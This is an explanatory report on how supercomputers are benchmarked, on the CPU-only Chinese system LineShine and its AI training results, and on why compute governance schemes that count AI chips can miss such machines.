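# Supercomputers without GPUs and the limits of governing AI by counting chips

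## How supercomputers are ranked, and why AI governance came to rely on chips

A supercomputer is a large set of processors that work together on one problem over a fast network. Governments and universities have mostly bought them for science and engineering, from weather forecasts to simulations of nuclear weapons. Over the past decade or so, technology companies have built similar clusters to train neural networks, and people who want some public control over AI have come to see the hardware as the best place to apply it. This approach is usually called compute governance, which means steering or monitoring AI development through the computing power it needs. Most compute governance schemes license, count or locate particular chips. LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, has none of the chips these schemes usually target. How much that matters depends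 on what its kind of processor can do and what each rule counts.

### Processors, matrices and precision

A central processing unit (CPU) is a general-purpose processor that can run anything from a database to a weather model, and can run a whole computer by itself. A graphics processing unit (GPU) normally works under a CPU's direction. It began as a chip for drawing images, which requires repeating the same simple arithmetic over millions of pixels, so its designers gave most of the silicon to arithmetic units and left the CPU to assign the work. A GPU is one kind of accelerator, which is any chip that speeds up heavy arithmetic for a CPU. Other accelerators, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, are AI ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), designed for neural networks from the start.

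All of these chips contain a matrix engine, a circuit that multiplies two small matrices in one instruction. Early processors worked on one pair of numbers at a time, and later ones could apply a single instruction to a whole row of numbers. Domke, Vatai and colleagues (2021), in *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing*, found matrix engines in Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and also in two CPUs then on their way to market, IBM's Power10 and Intel's Sapphire Rapids. The distinction between CPUs and AI chips was therefore already becoming less clear in 2021, but there was still a large difference in speed. Nvidia's A100 GPU had a theoretical peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 16 trillion for the Power10.

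Training a neural network takes this much silicon because it is mostly matrix multiplication. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, in which every entry is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights form a matrix, and training adjusts them. Developers process many examples at once, so the inputs and outputs form matrices too. With *b* examples, *m* inputs and *n* outputs, the layer needs about 2*bmn* operations, one multiplication and one addition for each combination of example, input and output. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes two more matrix multiplications of the same size, which brings the total to about six operations per weight per example. The total over a training run is the model's training compute, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs them.

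Training a neural network also involves work other than matrix multiplication. When Domke and colleagues trained ResNet50, an image-recognition network, on an Nvidia V100, the chip's matrix engines doubled the speed, although their tests of multiplication alone had suggested a gain of about seven times. Large language models rely more on multiplication than ResNet50 does, but no real job runs at a chip's peak rate.

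A chip's speed also depends on numerical precision, because shorter numbers take less memory and smaller circuits, so designers can fit in many more operations per second. A number in FP64 format takes 64 bits and carries about 16 decimal digits. FP16 takes 16 bits and carries about three digits, and its largest value is 65,504, as the benchmark designer Jack Dongarra told The Next Platform, a supercomputing trade publication. BF16, another 16-bit format, has fewer digits but a far wider range, and INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits. AI training can use short formats because each adjustment to the weights is already a noisy estimate, so a little rounding error makes little difference. A simulation has less room for error because each step feeds into the next.

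A machine's apparent size depends greatly on the numerical precision at which it is measured. Lux, a new system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has just over 4,000 AMD GPUs. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) lists its capacity as 317 petaflop/s in FP64, 20 exaflop/s in an 8-bit format and 40 exaflop/s in a 4-bit one. (A petaflop/s is 10^15 operations a second and an exaflop/s is 10^18.) The 4-bit figure is 126 times the FP64 figure for the same hardware, so a figure for "computing power" that leaves out the precision is close to meaningless.

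### What the TOP500 measures

The TOP500 list has appeared every June and November since 1993. An owner or manufacturer runs a benchmark and submits the result by a deadline, and the organisers cross-check their sources and contact a random sample of sites. The call for participation (TOP500, 2026) limits the list to general-purpose systems that stay in use for an extended period, which rules out machines assembled only to win a place. Entry is voluntary, and *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (The Next Platform, 2025) named China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois as boycotters.

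Supercomputers are ranked by their scores on High Performance Linpack (HPL). The machine solves a "dense" system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, meaning every unknown can appear in every equation. The standard method takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, and the score is that count divided by the time taken. For 20 million equations, that is about 5.3 × 10^21 operations, which a machine running at one exaflop/s would finish in about an hour and a half. The rules require 64-bit arithmetic throughout and forbid both faster multiplication algorithms and solving the system in low precision, then refining the answer.

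According to TOP500, no other realistic application comes closer to a machine's theoretical peak than HPL, so its scores flatter the machines it ranks. HPL is also only a partial guide to AI performance. Like AI training, it spends most of its time multiplying dense matrices, but it does so in 64-bit floating point (FP64), which training rarely uses. Replacing a chip's FP64 circuits with 8-bit ones therefore makes it better for AI but lowers its HPL score.

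The High Performance Conjugate Gradient test (HPCG) uses sparse equations, in which each unknown depends on only a few others. The processor does little arithmetic on each number it fetches and spends most of its time waiting for memory. El Capitan, the American machine ranked second on the TOP500, reaches 1,809 petaflop/s on HPL but 17.41 on HPCG, less than 1 percent of its HPL score. Fugaku, a Japanese machine without accelerators, ranks ninth on HPL and third on HPCG. A good HPCG score is a fair sign that a machine will run simulations well. It is weak evidence of how well the machine will train AI models, though fast memory does help when a trained model generates text.

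HPL-MxP comes closest to measuring AI performance. Unlike HPL, it lets the machine factorize the matrix in low precision and then correct the rough solution in repeated passes until, as *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) explains, it reaches the 64-bit accuracy that HPL demands. The score credits the machine with all the 64-bit operations that the ordinary method would have needed. On a big problem the correction takes little time, so nearly all the time goes into the low-precision stage, and Lockwood, in *HPL MxP*, concludes that the score essentially measures matrix-engine speed. He means this as a criticism, because a scientist learns little from it about 64-bit work, but it makes the benchmark more useful for judging a machine's potential for AI. Lockwood also reports that the organisers set a floor of 16 bits after entrants began to use 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubled their scores. The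 score therefore doesn't reflect what a machine can do below 16 bits, where recent AI chips can do a great deal.

The scores in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), from June, show how far the order can shift. All four machines below have accelerators.

| Machine | HPL (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (petaflop/s) | HPL-MxP as a multiple of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 17.41 | 16,700 | 9.2 |
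| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 14.05 | 11,400 | 8.4 |
| Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 5.61 | 11,600 | 11.5 |
| CHIE-4 (Japan) | 135 | 3.76 | 3,300 | 24.4 |

CHIE-4 belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank and uses Nvidia's B200, a GPU made for AI. It ranked 21st on HPL in June and seventh on HPL-MxP. Even HPL-MxP is only a proxy for AI training, because it consists of one huge algebra problem, whereas a training run lasts for weeks, reads vast amounts of data and has to survive hardware failures.

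The Green500 ranks supercomputers by their HPL score divided by the electrical power they draw. Its leader, a French system named KAIROS, achieves 73.28 gigaflop/s (billions of operations a second) per watt and draws just 46 kilowatts. Smaller machines have a slight advantage over larger ones of the same design. Because HPL tests 64-bit arithmetic, the ranking measures energy efficiency for that kind of work and doesn't show how much electricity a training run would use on the same machine.

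### The list in November 2026

TOP500 (2026) published its 68th edition on November 16, 2026, with the top ten unchanged. Only 27 systems were new, the fewest ever. The list includes 291 machines with accelerators, or 58.2 percent, up from 275 in June, according to *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), though TOP500's own June summary has 276. The 500 systems total 19.57 exaflop/s on HPL, and the lowest-ranked reaches 2.857 petaflop/s. The United States has 163 systems on the list and China has 18, according to a Xinhua report carried by Qazinform (2026) as *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking*.

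Turnover on the list is low even though large computers are still being built. *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (ITPro, 2026) attributes this to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, which are buying up memory and other components. Their own machines are mostly missing from the list, though Microsoft's Eagle is in seventh place. ITPro cites the research group Epoch AI, which tracks 96 large AI sites and estimates that the two biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, have a combined capacity equal to about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. Lux entered the TOP500 at number 14 with 4,000-odd GPUs. Even if each of those is worth several H100s, the two sites are far larger than nearly everything on the list. Because the TOP500 includes only systems submitted voluntarily, most of them scientific, China's 18 entries are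 also a poor guide to its computing capacity.

That leaves 209 machines without accelerators. Such machines typically run weather and climate models, fluid dynamics, materials science and engineering work such as crash tests. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and repeatedly updates each one from its neighbours, which is much closer to HPCG than to HPL. *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision*, a 2025 paper on a benchmark for sparse problems, notes that memory bandwidth limits most scientific simulation codes, and that only a few applications with mostly dense matrices have gained much from FP16.

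Domke and colleagues examined a year of records from Japan's CPU-only K computer, covering 487,563 applications. Programs that probably used dense matrix multiplication accounted for 53.4 percent of the computing time for which there were sufficiently detailed records. The researchers could not tell how long those programs spent multiplying matrices, so they treated the figure as a ceiling and concluded that matrix engines would, at best, have halved the machine's workload. The data cover only one machine in 2018 and 2019, but they help explain why a laboratory buying a computer for simulation might not pay extra for matrix engines, and why a computer without accelerators could long seem irrelevant to AI.

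### Why compute looked governable

The fullest statement of the case for compute governance comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data, algorithms and trained models are files, which people can copy and send anywhere. Chips are physical objects. The authors argue that computing power has four properties that make it easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI:

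- Detectability: large-scale training often takes thousands of specialized chips in a big data center that draws a lot of power.
- Excludability: a supplier or government can keep users from getting AI chips.
- Quantifiability: people can measure computing power, report it and verify the reports.
- Supply chain concentration: a handful of firms dominate key steps in making AI chips, including design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits.

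The case for governing AI through chips starts from four properties of computing power and derives powers that a government might want, including visibility into who is developing advanced AI and some influence over which systems get built. The definitions of three of these properties mention AI chips or specialized chips. The definition of the fourth, quantifiability, does not, and it applies almost unchanged to a CPU-only machine because operations can be counted whatever circuit performs them. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, GovAI's summary of the same work, gives the operations per second that a chip can perform as an example of a measure. The Lux figures show that this measure needs a stated precision.

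Large CPU machines are still partly detectable. An observer can find one because it needs a building, cooling and tens of megawatts of power, just as a GPU cluster does, but can't infer its purpose from the hardware. CPUs might be there for other work, such as weather forecasting, whereas a hall full of AI accelerators is very probably there for AI.

Excludability weakens the most when the chips are CPUs rather than AI chips. Refusing to sell someone an AI chip is practical because it is a distinct product with a limited set of buyers. CPUs go into every server in the world, so a government that rationed them would be rationing computing in general. Concentration holds up better, at least upstream, because the most advanced CPUs depend on much the same factories and lithography machines as AI chips. Design is less of a bottleneck, since more organisations can design a capable CPU than can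 design an AI chip to match Nvidia's.

The 2024 argument was reasonable for its time, when specialized chips did nearly all large-scale training, as they still do. According to the TOP500 text that ITPro quotes, five American hyperscalers owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Counting accelerators is a good approximation as long as every other way of training a large model costs far more. That could change with prices and engineering, but a rule with "AI chip" written into its text makes no allowance for such a change.

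A scheme of this kind can miss a machine in three ways. The first is a gap in definition, where the rule covers accelerators and the machine has none, even though the regulator knows about the machine and has jurisdiction over it. The second is a gap in legal reach, because a government can bind its own companies, and foreign ones that need its technology or market, but has little hold over a state that builds a computer from its own parts. The third is a gap in visibility, where nobody outside knows that the machine exists or how large it is. In its November *TOP500* report, insideHPC (2025) remarked that China was known to have several exascale-class systems (machines at or near one exaflop/s) but no longer took part in the list.

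These gaps need different remedies. Legislators can fix a definition by redrafting it, perhaps to count operations at a stated precision instead of chips. Extending legal reach requires allies, a treaty or control over something the builder cannot make at home. Better visibility requires inspection or intelligence. One machine can also fall into several gaps at once. LineShine's operators made it visible by submitting a score in June, but that did not change which processors a rule covers or whom it binds.

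## LineShine, the CPU-only machine that leads the TOP500

LineShine is at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, which built it with the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center and other partners. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the machine and dates the start of hardware development to 2023. *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer* (Maruccia, 2026) described its first place in the June 2026 ranking as the surprise debut of an unannounced system. However, two Chinese research groups had posted preprints in April and May describing LineShine's processors, memory and network, as well as the AI models they were training on it. Outsiders who read these preprints had a good idea of the machine's size before the TOP500 ranking was published.

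### The processor and the machine

LineShine's processor, the LX2, has 304 cores on two dies (separate pieces of silicon in one package). The cores run Armv9, an instruction set from the British company Arm. Each core has a vector unit, which applies one instruction to a row of numbers, and its own matrix engine, which Arm calls the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME).

The matrix engine takes two rows of eight 64-bit numbers, multiplies every number in the first row by every number in the second, and adds the 64 results to running totals in an eight-by-eight grid of storage. After the core repeats this for all the matching columns and rows of two matrices, the grid holds one block of their product. Each core does 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle, so with 304 cores running at 1.55 billion cycles a second, the chip reaches its published peak of 60.3 trillion 64-bit operations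 a second. *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) works backward from this peak to infer the size of the matrix engine. It also notes that each thread on the LX2 fills its own grid, whereas many threads on a GPU share the work of one matrix multiplication.

A row holds more numbers when they are shorter, so the peak rises to 120.6 trillion operations a second in FP32, about 240 trillion in FP16 or BF16, and 960 trillion in INT8.

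Each processor has 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can deliver about 4 terabytes a second, and 256 GB of slower DDR5, the standard server memory. Two processors make a node. The network, called LingQi, gives each node 1.6 terabits a second, but Lockwood infers from the published diagrams that the top of the network has about an eighth of the capacity of the bottom. This design needs fewer optical links but can slow jobs in which every node exchanges data with distant ones.

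The sources disagree on LineShine's memory and node count. Dongarra mostly gives 32 GB of HBM per processor but 64 GB in one passage. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), co-written by LineShine's chief designer, Yutong Lu, gives 32 GB per processor and 64 GB per node, so Dongarra's larger figure is probably the total for a node. Node counts range from 20,480 in the spring papers to 23,552, which Lockwood derives from a network diagram. Tom's Hardware lists 13,789,440 cores for the ranked run, which is exactly 22,680 nodes at 608 cores per node. The other counts may describe earlier stages of construction or include nodes that were not used in the run.

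Nobody has said publicly who designed or manufactured the LX2. Much of the press names Huawei. Tom's Hardware called the cores Huawei-designed in a headline, and Maruccia wrote that the chip was "thought to be" Huawei's. ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026) cites an analysis by Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, that referred to "Huawei's LX2". LineShine's software includes Huawei's mathematics and communication libraries, which is circumstantial evidence, but another company's Arm chip could use those too. The attribution is a reasonable guess, and it matters mainly for the controls on chipmaking, which depend on who could have produced the chip and its memory.

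### Why LineShine wins at 64 bits and loses at 16

The obvious comparison is El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced. The scores come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) and the power figures from Tom's Hardware.

| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| HPL (64-bit, dense) | 2.198 exaflop/s | 1.809 exaflop/s |
| HPCG (sparse) | 22.00 petaflop/s | 17.41 petaflop/s |
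| HPL-MxP (mixed precision) | 7.92 exaflop/s | 16.7 exaflop/s |
| HPL-MxP as a multiple of HPL | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| Power | 42.2 MW | 29.7 MW |
| HPL per watt | 52.07 gigaflop/s | 60.94 gigaflop/s |

The HPL score is easy to check. Dongarra reports a problem with 37,647,359 equations, which takes about 3.56 × 10^22 operations. Lockwood gives the running time as 16,181 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Dividing the operations by the time gives 2.198 exaflop/s. The matrix alone fills about 11.3 petabytes, nearly eight times LineShine's total HBM, so most of it must have been held in ordinary memory while the processors worked through it in pieces. They still reached 80 percent of their theoretical peak, a good result for a new machine.

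LineShine also leads on HPCG, a test that depends on memory speed. Its score is about 0.8 percent of the machine's 64-bit peak, which is normal for that test. Fugaku, which comes third, also puts HBM beside CPU cores. LineShine's HPL and HPCG results suggest that it is a strong machine for simulation, though it uses a lot of electricity. El Capitan does about 17 percent more HPL work per watt.

On HPL-MxP, LineShine drops to fourth place, behind El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier. TOP500 attributes its modest gain over HPL to a CPU-only design without dedicated low-precision accelerators. The LX2 chip's peak rate is four times as high in FP16 as in FP64, so 16-bit arithmetic could raise the score at most about fourfold, and LineShine's rose 3.6 times. That score is roughly 73 percent of the machine's 16-bit peak. Better software could add a little, but the chip doesn't have enough 16-bit circuitry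 to catch El Capitan, which gets over 99 percent of its performance from GPUs, according to slides by Dongarra that Argonne National Laboratory (2026) published.

Accelerator designers divide up the silicon differently. In *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same AI training code on LineShine and on a Chinese machine with accelerators, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS). Each CNIS accelerator peaks at 32.7 trillion operations a second in FP64 and 470 trillion in FP16, about 14 times as many, compared with four times on LineShine. Together, the machine's 45,056 accelerators peak at about 1.5 exaflop/s in FP64, well short of LineShine's 2.7, but about 21 exaflop/s in FP16, roughly double LineShine's.

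CNIS would make the top ten of the TOP500 even if it reached only half its 64-bit peak on HPL, but no machine matching its description appears there. On paper, it has more potential for AI than LineShine, the Chinese system that leads the list. Unlike LineShine, CNIS would also fall under a rule about accelerators, if the regulator had jurisdiction and knew about the machine.

### What researchers have trained on it

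Benchmarks leave out much of what makes AI training hard, so the two papers from the spring are better evidence. In *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model that rebuilds satellite images from very small compressed versions. Satellites photograph the same places repeatedly, so a model that has learned what the Earth usually looks like can fill in detail lost in compression. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and has 6.3 billion parameters, or weights.

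The training sustained 1.54 exaflop/s in BF16 on 20,480 nodes. The paper also gives a "peak" of 2.16 exaflop/s, but that figure excludes communication between nodes and reading data, which any real job requires. The nodes have a combined 16-bit peak of 9.83 exaflop/s, so utilization, the share of that peak the job sustained, was 15.7 percent.

That is low by the standards of GPU clusters. In Zhang and colleagues' table of earlier work, MegaScale reached 55 percent while training a 175-billion-parameter language model on 12,288 Nvidia A100s. It sustained 2.17 exaflop/s, about 40 percent more than LineShine, with GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Other GPU runs in the table did less well, with one on 6,144 H100s reaching 23 percent and a climate model on 65,536 AMD processors reaching about 16 percent. The only other CPU run in the table, on 16,384 of the Fujitsu processors that Fugaku uses,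 managed about 2 percent, so LineShine is a large step forward for CPU training.

The researchers ran 20 iterations and averaged the times of the last ten. Steps took about 5 to 13 seconds in their tests on 128 nodes, so the measurement probably lasted a few minutes. They also report that the full machine needed only 50 steps to reach an error level that a four-node run still hadn't reached after 5,000. But if each node handled the same amount of data per step in both runs, the full machine processed 5,120 times as much data per step and had seen about 50 times as much in total by then, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds.

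Zhou and colleagues trained models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, a fast substitute for quantum-mechanical calculations. These models need FP32 because 16-bit rounding would spoil the simulations that use them. Training also requires second derivatives, because the forces are derivatives of the energy and training differentiates them again. The largest version, with 11.5 billion parameters, reached 1.2 exaflop/s during training on 20,480 nodes, or 24 percent of the FP32 peak. It sustained 1.03 exaflop/s over 1,000 steps, counting start-up and data loading. The researchers used that version only to test scaling, and the only model they trained fully has 1.09 billion parameters.

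CNIS reached 36 percent of its FP32 peak on the same model, a higher share than LineShine, but ran slightly slower, at 1.05 exaflop/s. LineShine has the higher FP32 peak, and it loses its lead over accelerators only in the shorter number formats that most AI developers prefer.

### The software behind those figures

Neither group could use standard software without changes. PyTorch, the usual framework for training neural networks, is designed for a GPU that computes and communicates at the same time while a CPU hands out the work. On LineShine, the CPU cores have to do all three jobs. Zhou and colleagues divided each cluster of 38 cores into 32 for arithmetic, five for communication and one for the operating system, and wrote a scheduler that overlaps tasks much as a GPU does. These and other changes cut the time for a training step of the largest model from 40.7 seconds to 8.14.

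Memory was the other main difficulty. Each cluster has its own 4 GB stack of HBM, and Zhang and colleagues measured 450 gigabytes a second when cores read from their own stack but only 45 when they read from the other processor's. The parameters, intermediate results and optimizer data for a large model don't fit in 4 GB, so the researchers had to choose what to hold in the fast HBM at each moment and keep the rest in DDR5.

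Their record of single-node step times for the 6.3-billion-parameter model shows where the effort paid off:

| Stage of optimization | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| Vendor's mathematics library | 51.31 |
| Better placement of data in HBM | 26.32 |
| New vector and matrix code | 7.68 |
| Faster communication | 6.12 |
| Overlapping PyTorch's own overhead with computation | 4.98 |

The largest single gain came from the new vector and matrix code. *Demystifying ARM SME to Optimize General Matrix Multiplications* (2025) helps explain why the gain could be so large. On Arm chips with SME, the matrix engine shares a cache, a small store of fast memory, with the ordinary cores. Existing open-source libraries split matrices into blocks that fit this cache badly, so the engine is sometimes idle until data arrives.

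Future users can reuse much of this work. Dongarra describes a shared library for LineShine that works with PyTorch, and a tool that finds suitable calculations in existing programs and turns them into matrix operations without changes to the source code. Part of the effort behind the ten-fold speed-up on a single node was therefore work that only early users had to do, and utilization could well rise above 16 percent.

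Both models are far smaller than a frontier language model. GLM-5.2, an open-weight language model from June 2026, has 744 billion parameters (Matsuoka, 2026, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*). Training a model that size requires splitting it across many nodes and constantly moving intermediate results between them, which loads the network more heavily than either group did. The Shenzhen center says LineShine also trains language models at large scale, according to Maruccia. That may be true, but the measured evidence comes only from the two scientific models.

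### LineShine's size in training days and H100s

Laws on AI often set thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 training operations. At 1.54 exaflop/s, LineShine would take about 75 days to perform 10^25 operations and about two years to perform 10^26. The shorter run would use about 76 gigawatt-hours of electricity if the machine drew as much power as it does on HPL. With all 22,680 nodes at 40 percent utilization, the two runs would take about 27 days and nine months.

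A training run of 10^25 operations is feasible on LineShine if the machine does nearly nothing else for a couple of months. A run of 10^26 would be slow enough that newer hardware might overtake it before it finished. Both estimates assume that the machine keeps running. The run by Zhou and colleagues took about three hours, including 24 minutes of start-up, and used roughly 10^22 operations. A run a thousand times as long would have to continue despite failed processors and broken network links, and neither paper tests that.

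People who track AI hardware usually measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same capacity. LineShine's figure varies a great deal with the kind of capacity being compared. The table shows the machine's theoretical totals divided by Nvidia's published figures for one H100.

| Measure | LineShine, 22,680 nodes | One H100 | H100s needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit arithmetic | 2.74 × 10^18 per second | 67 × 10^12 per second | 41,000 |
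| 16-bit arithmetic | 10.9 × 10^18 per second | 989 × 10^12 per second | 11,000 |
| 8-bit integer arithmetic | 43.5 × 10^18 per second | 1,979 × 10^12 per second | 22,000 |
| HBM capacity | 1.45 petabytes | 80 gigabytes | 18,000 |
| HBM bandwidth | 181 petabytes per second | 3.35 terabytes per second | 54,000 |

The 16-bit row matters most for training, and the figure of 11,000 is if anything too high, because LineShine's utilization is low. Developers also train with 8-bit formats, but mostly floating-point ones, which Dongarra does not list for the LX2. The integer rate matters more for running finished models and for US export rules, which multiply a chip's speed by its bit length.

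LineShine's 11,000 H100 equivalents are about half a percent of the 2.1 million that Epoch AI estimates for the two largest AI sites together. LineShine is also a small part of China's computing capacity. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) quotes an official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology who put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September. The state-run newspaper doesn't give the numerical precision of this figure. If it is 16 bits, LineShine accounts for about 0.4 percent of the total.

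A register of accelerators would list none for LineShine, although its training capacity is roughly that of 11,000 H100s. That error is real but small compared with the capacity of the sites that train frontier models, and on present numbers it doesn't create a way around a limit on large-scale training. The design could grow to 100,000 nodes, the upper limit that Lockwood cites from the Shenzhen center. A machine of that size would match about 49,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and draw around 186 MW at the present rate per node. It would still be a modest AI site by 2026 standards, and it would use a very large amount of power for its performance.

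### Can CPUs with matrix engines replace GPUs?

Dongarra thinks LineShine points to a new direction for supercomputing. Most large machines attach GPUs to their CPUs, but LineShine has matrix hardware built into the CPU, a design that Lu calls "online acceleration". His case rests mostly on scientific work that mixes simulation with AI. One example is a global climate simulation on a one-kilometer grid, in which neural networks replace some of the physics calculations and reduce the computing required by a reported 62 percent. Such a program constantly switches between ordinary code and matrix multiplication. LineShine runs both on the same core, whereas on a machine like CNIS each switch may mean moving data between the CPU and an accelerator over a link that carries 64 gigabytes a second.

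The advantage is smaller than it looks. LineShine's programmers avoid that link, but they still have to move data between HBM and DDR5, and much of the work in both training papers went into managing this. GPU makers have also been reducing the advantage. El Capitan's AMD chips, for example, put CPU and GPU cores in one package.

There is an older dispute about whether simulation needs matrix engines at all. Domke and colleagues asked whether the silicon would be better used for something else, and they judged by the programs scientists were then running, only some of which multiplied dense matrices. LineShine's developers have rewritten other kinds of calculation to fit the hardware, for example by recasting the cell-by-cell updates of weather codes as matrix multiplication. Dongarra reports speed-ups of up to 4.1 times over code that a compiler had vectorized automatically. This weakens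 the earlier conclusion, because rewriting code can increase the share of work that matrix engines speed up.

Some workloads use little of LineShine's peak speed. Feng and colleagues used 18,432 nodes to simulate a network of 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, and sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, roughly 1 percent of those nodes' 64-bit peak. The simulation mostly sends huge numbers of tiny messages and looks up scattered entries in memory, so it relies on the interconnect and the HBM and leaves the matrix engines nearly idle.

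The case for CPUs is much weaker for training large AI models. An LX2 draws 690 watts and an H100 about 700, but the H100 has four times the peak 16-bit performance, and it is already an old chip that went on sale in 2022. An organization that can buy GPUs and mainly wants to train language models has little reason to choose LineShine's design, though it may be good enough for one that can't buy them or needs a simulation machine anyway. The TOP500 ranking measures 64-bit arithmetic, so it doesn't help in choosing between the two designs for AI training.

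GPUs may also take over the work that CPUs still do best. Recent accelerators give less and less space to 64-bit circuits, which should favor machines like LineShine for science, but *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) claims that this hardly matters because 8-bit matrix engines can imitate 64-bit arithmetic. Software splits each long number into several short ones, multiplies those separately and reassembles the result. This takes many more operations, but in a great deal of scientific code the processor is waiting for memory anyway, so the extra arithmetic would add almost no time. The claim covers only work that can be expressed as matrix multiplication, and the paper calls the overhead of splitting the numbers the pivotal open question. If the claim holds, LineShine's lead in FP64 will be a weaker guide to its usefulness, even for science.

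Matsuoka, who directs Fugaku's home institute and was one of Domke's co-authors, classes LineShine with the national-laboratory machines that governments buy to fulfil a mission, so it doesn't have to earn back its cost by selling AI services. He adds that such machines can still affect the AI market by running open-weight models for domestic users at prices that don't reflect the cost of the hardware.

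LineShine is better suited to running models than to training them. To generate each new word, a processor has to read the model's active weights from memory, so Matsuoka compares machines by how fast their memory delivers data. By that measure, LineShine equals 54,000 H100s, its best result in the table above. But each LX2 has only 32 GB of memory. A model like GLM-5.2 takes about 750 GB in an 8-bit format, which Matsuoka equates to ten H100s. The weights alone would need 24 LX2s, spread over 12 nodes that have to synchronize for every word, and the text that the model is working on would need more memory.

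## Sunway, Tianhe and Fugaku

Before LineShine, China built at least three very large computers around its own processors: Tianhe-3, Sunway TaihuLight and TaihuLight's larger successor. Japan built Fugaku. None of these machines has separate GPUs, and they are the best guide to how well such computers train AI models and how much outsiders can find out about them. A US decision about Intel processors is also part of the Chinese machines' history.

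### The chips Intel could not sell

At the start of 2015 the fastest machine on the TOP500 was Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, had built it from Intel's Xeon CPUs and Xeon Phi accelerators, and its peak performance was about 54 petaflop/s. Its operators planned to double that to over 110 petaflop/s within the year, according to New Electronics' *Intel blocked from working on world’s biggest supercomputer*, but they needed new Intel chips.

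In August 2014 the US Department of Commerce told Intel that it would need an export license for the Xeon chips, then rejected Intel's application. CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* identifies the customer as Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the government had not named as a restricted buyer. The refusal became public in April 2015, though The Register (2015) traced its formal basis to February 18.

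On that day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) took effect. The bureau runs export controls for the Commerce Department, and exporters need a license to send controlled goods to organisations on its Entity List. The rule added NUDT and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin because Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine, Tianhe-1A, were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". Officials would review license applications case by case.

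A restriction of this kind targets the buyer and covers every item under US export rules, so regulators don't have to define which chips count. A Xeon CPU needs a license just as a Xeon Phi accelerator does. But the restriction is effective only while the buyer needs American technology. MyJoyOnline, a regional news site, reported at the time that China was believed to be speeding up its own chipmaking in response.

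### Sunway TaihuLight

In June 2016, 14 months after the refusal became public, China took first place on the TOP500 with TaihuLight, a supercomputer built on a Chinese processor. TaihuLight must have been well under way before the refusal, because 14 months is very little time to design a processor and build a supercomputer around it. LineShine took about three years from the start of hardware development to its first ranking. People often say the refusal led to TaihuLight, but at most it gave Beijing another reason to pay for the next supercomputer.

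The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering & Technology developed TaihuLight for the national supercomputing center in Wuxi. It has 40,960 SW26010 processors, each with 260 cores in four groups. One core in each group manages the work and handles communication, and the other 64 do nearly all the arithmetic. Dongarra calculates in an appendix to his LineShine report that the 256 compute cores have a peak speed of 2.97 trillion operations a second, with each core performing eight 64-bit operations per cycle at 1.45 billion cycles a second. The four management cores add 0.09 trillion. The compute cores therefore supply 97 percent of the chip's peak speed, not far from the share that GPUs supply in El Capitan.

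Programming the SW26010's compute cores is also a little like programming a GPU. Each core has 64 kilobytes of local memory that the programmer has to fill and empty with explicit instructions, whereas an ordinary CPU core has a data cache that fills automatically. *PEPS++* (2018), a paper on simulating quantum systems with TaihuLight, compares this local memory to the shared memory in a GPU. Managing memory this way leaves more silicon for arithmetic but requires more work from programmers.

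On HPL, TaihuLight reached 93 petaflop/s out of a possible 125, or 74 percent. It ranked first on four consecutive lists, according to *Conceptual and Technical Challenges for High Performance Computing* (2020). On HPCG, the sparse test that depends on memory speed, it reached only 0.371 petaflop/s, or 0.3 percent of peak. Dongarra lists a run on 96 percent of Fugaku that scored about 4.5 times as high as TaihuLight on HPL and 35 times as high on HPCG. Much of the HPCG gap comes from Fugaku's high-bandwidth memory.

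TaihuLight therefore showed that China could lead the world in dense 64-bit arithmetic without an American processor, but had not yet solved the problem of supplying its own processors with data. LineShine's designers later did much better on memory.

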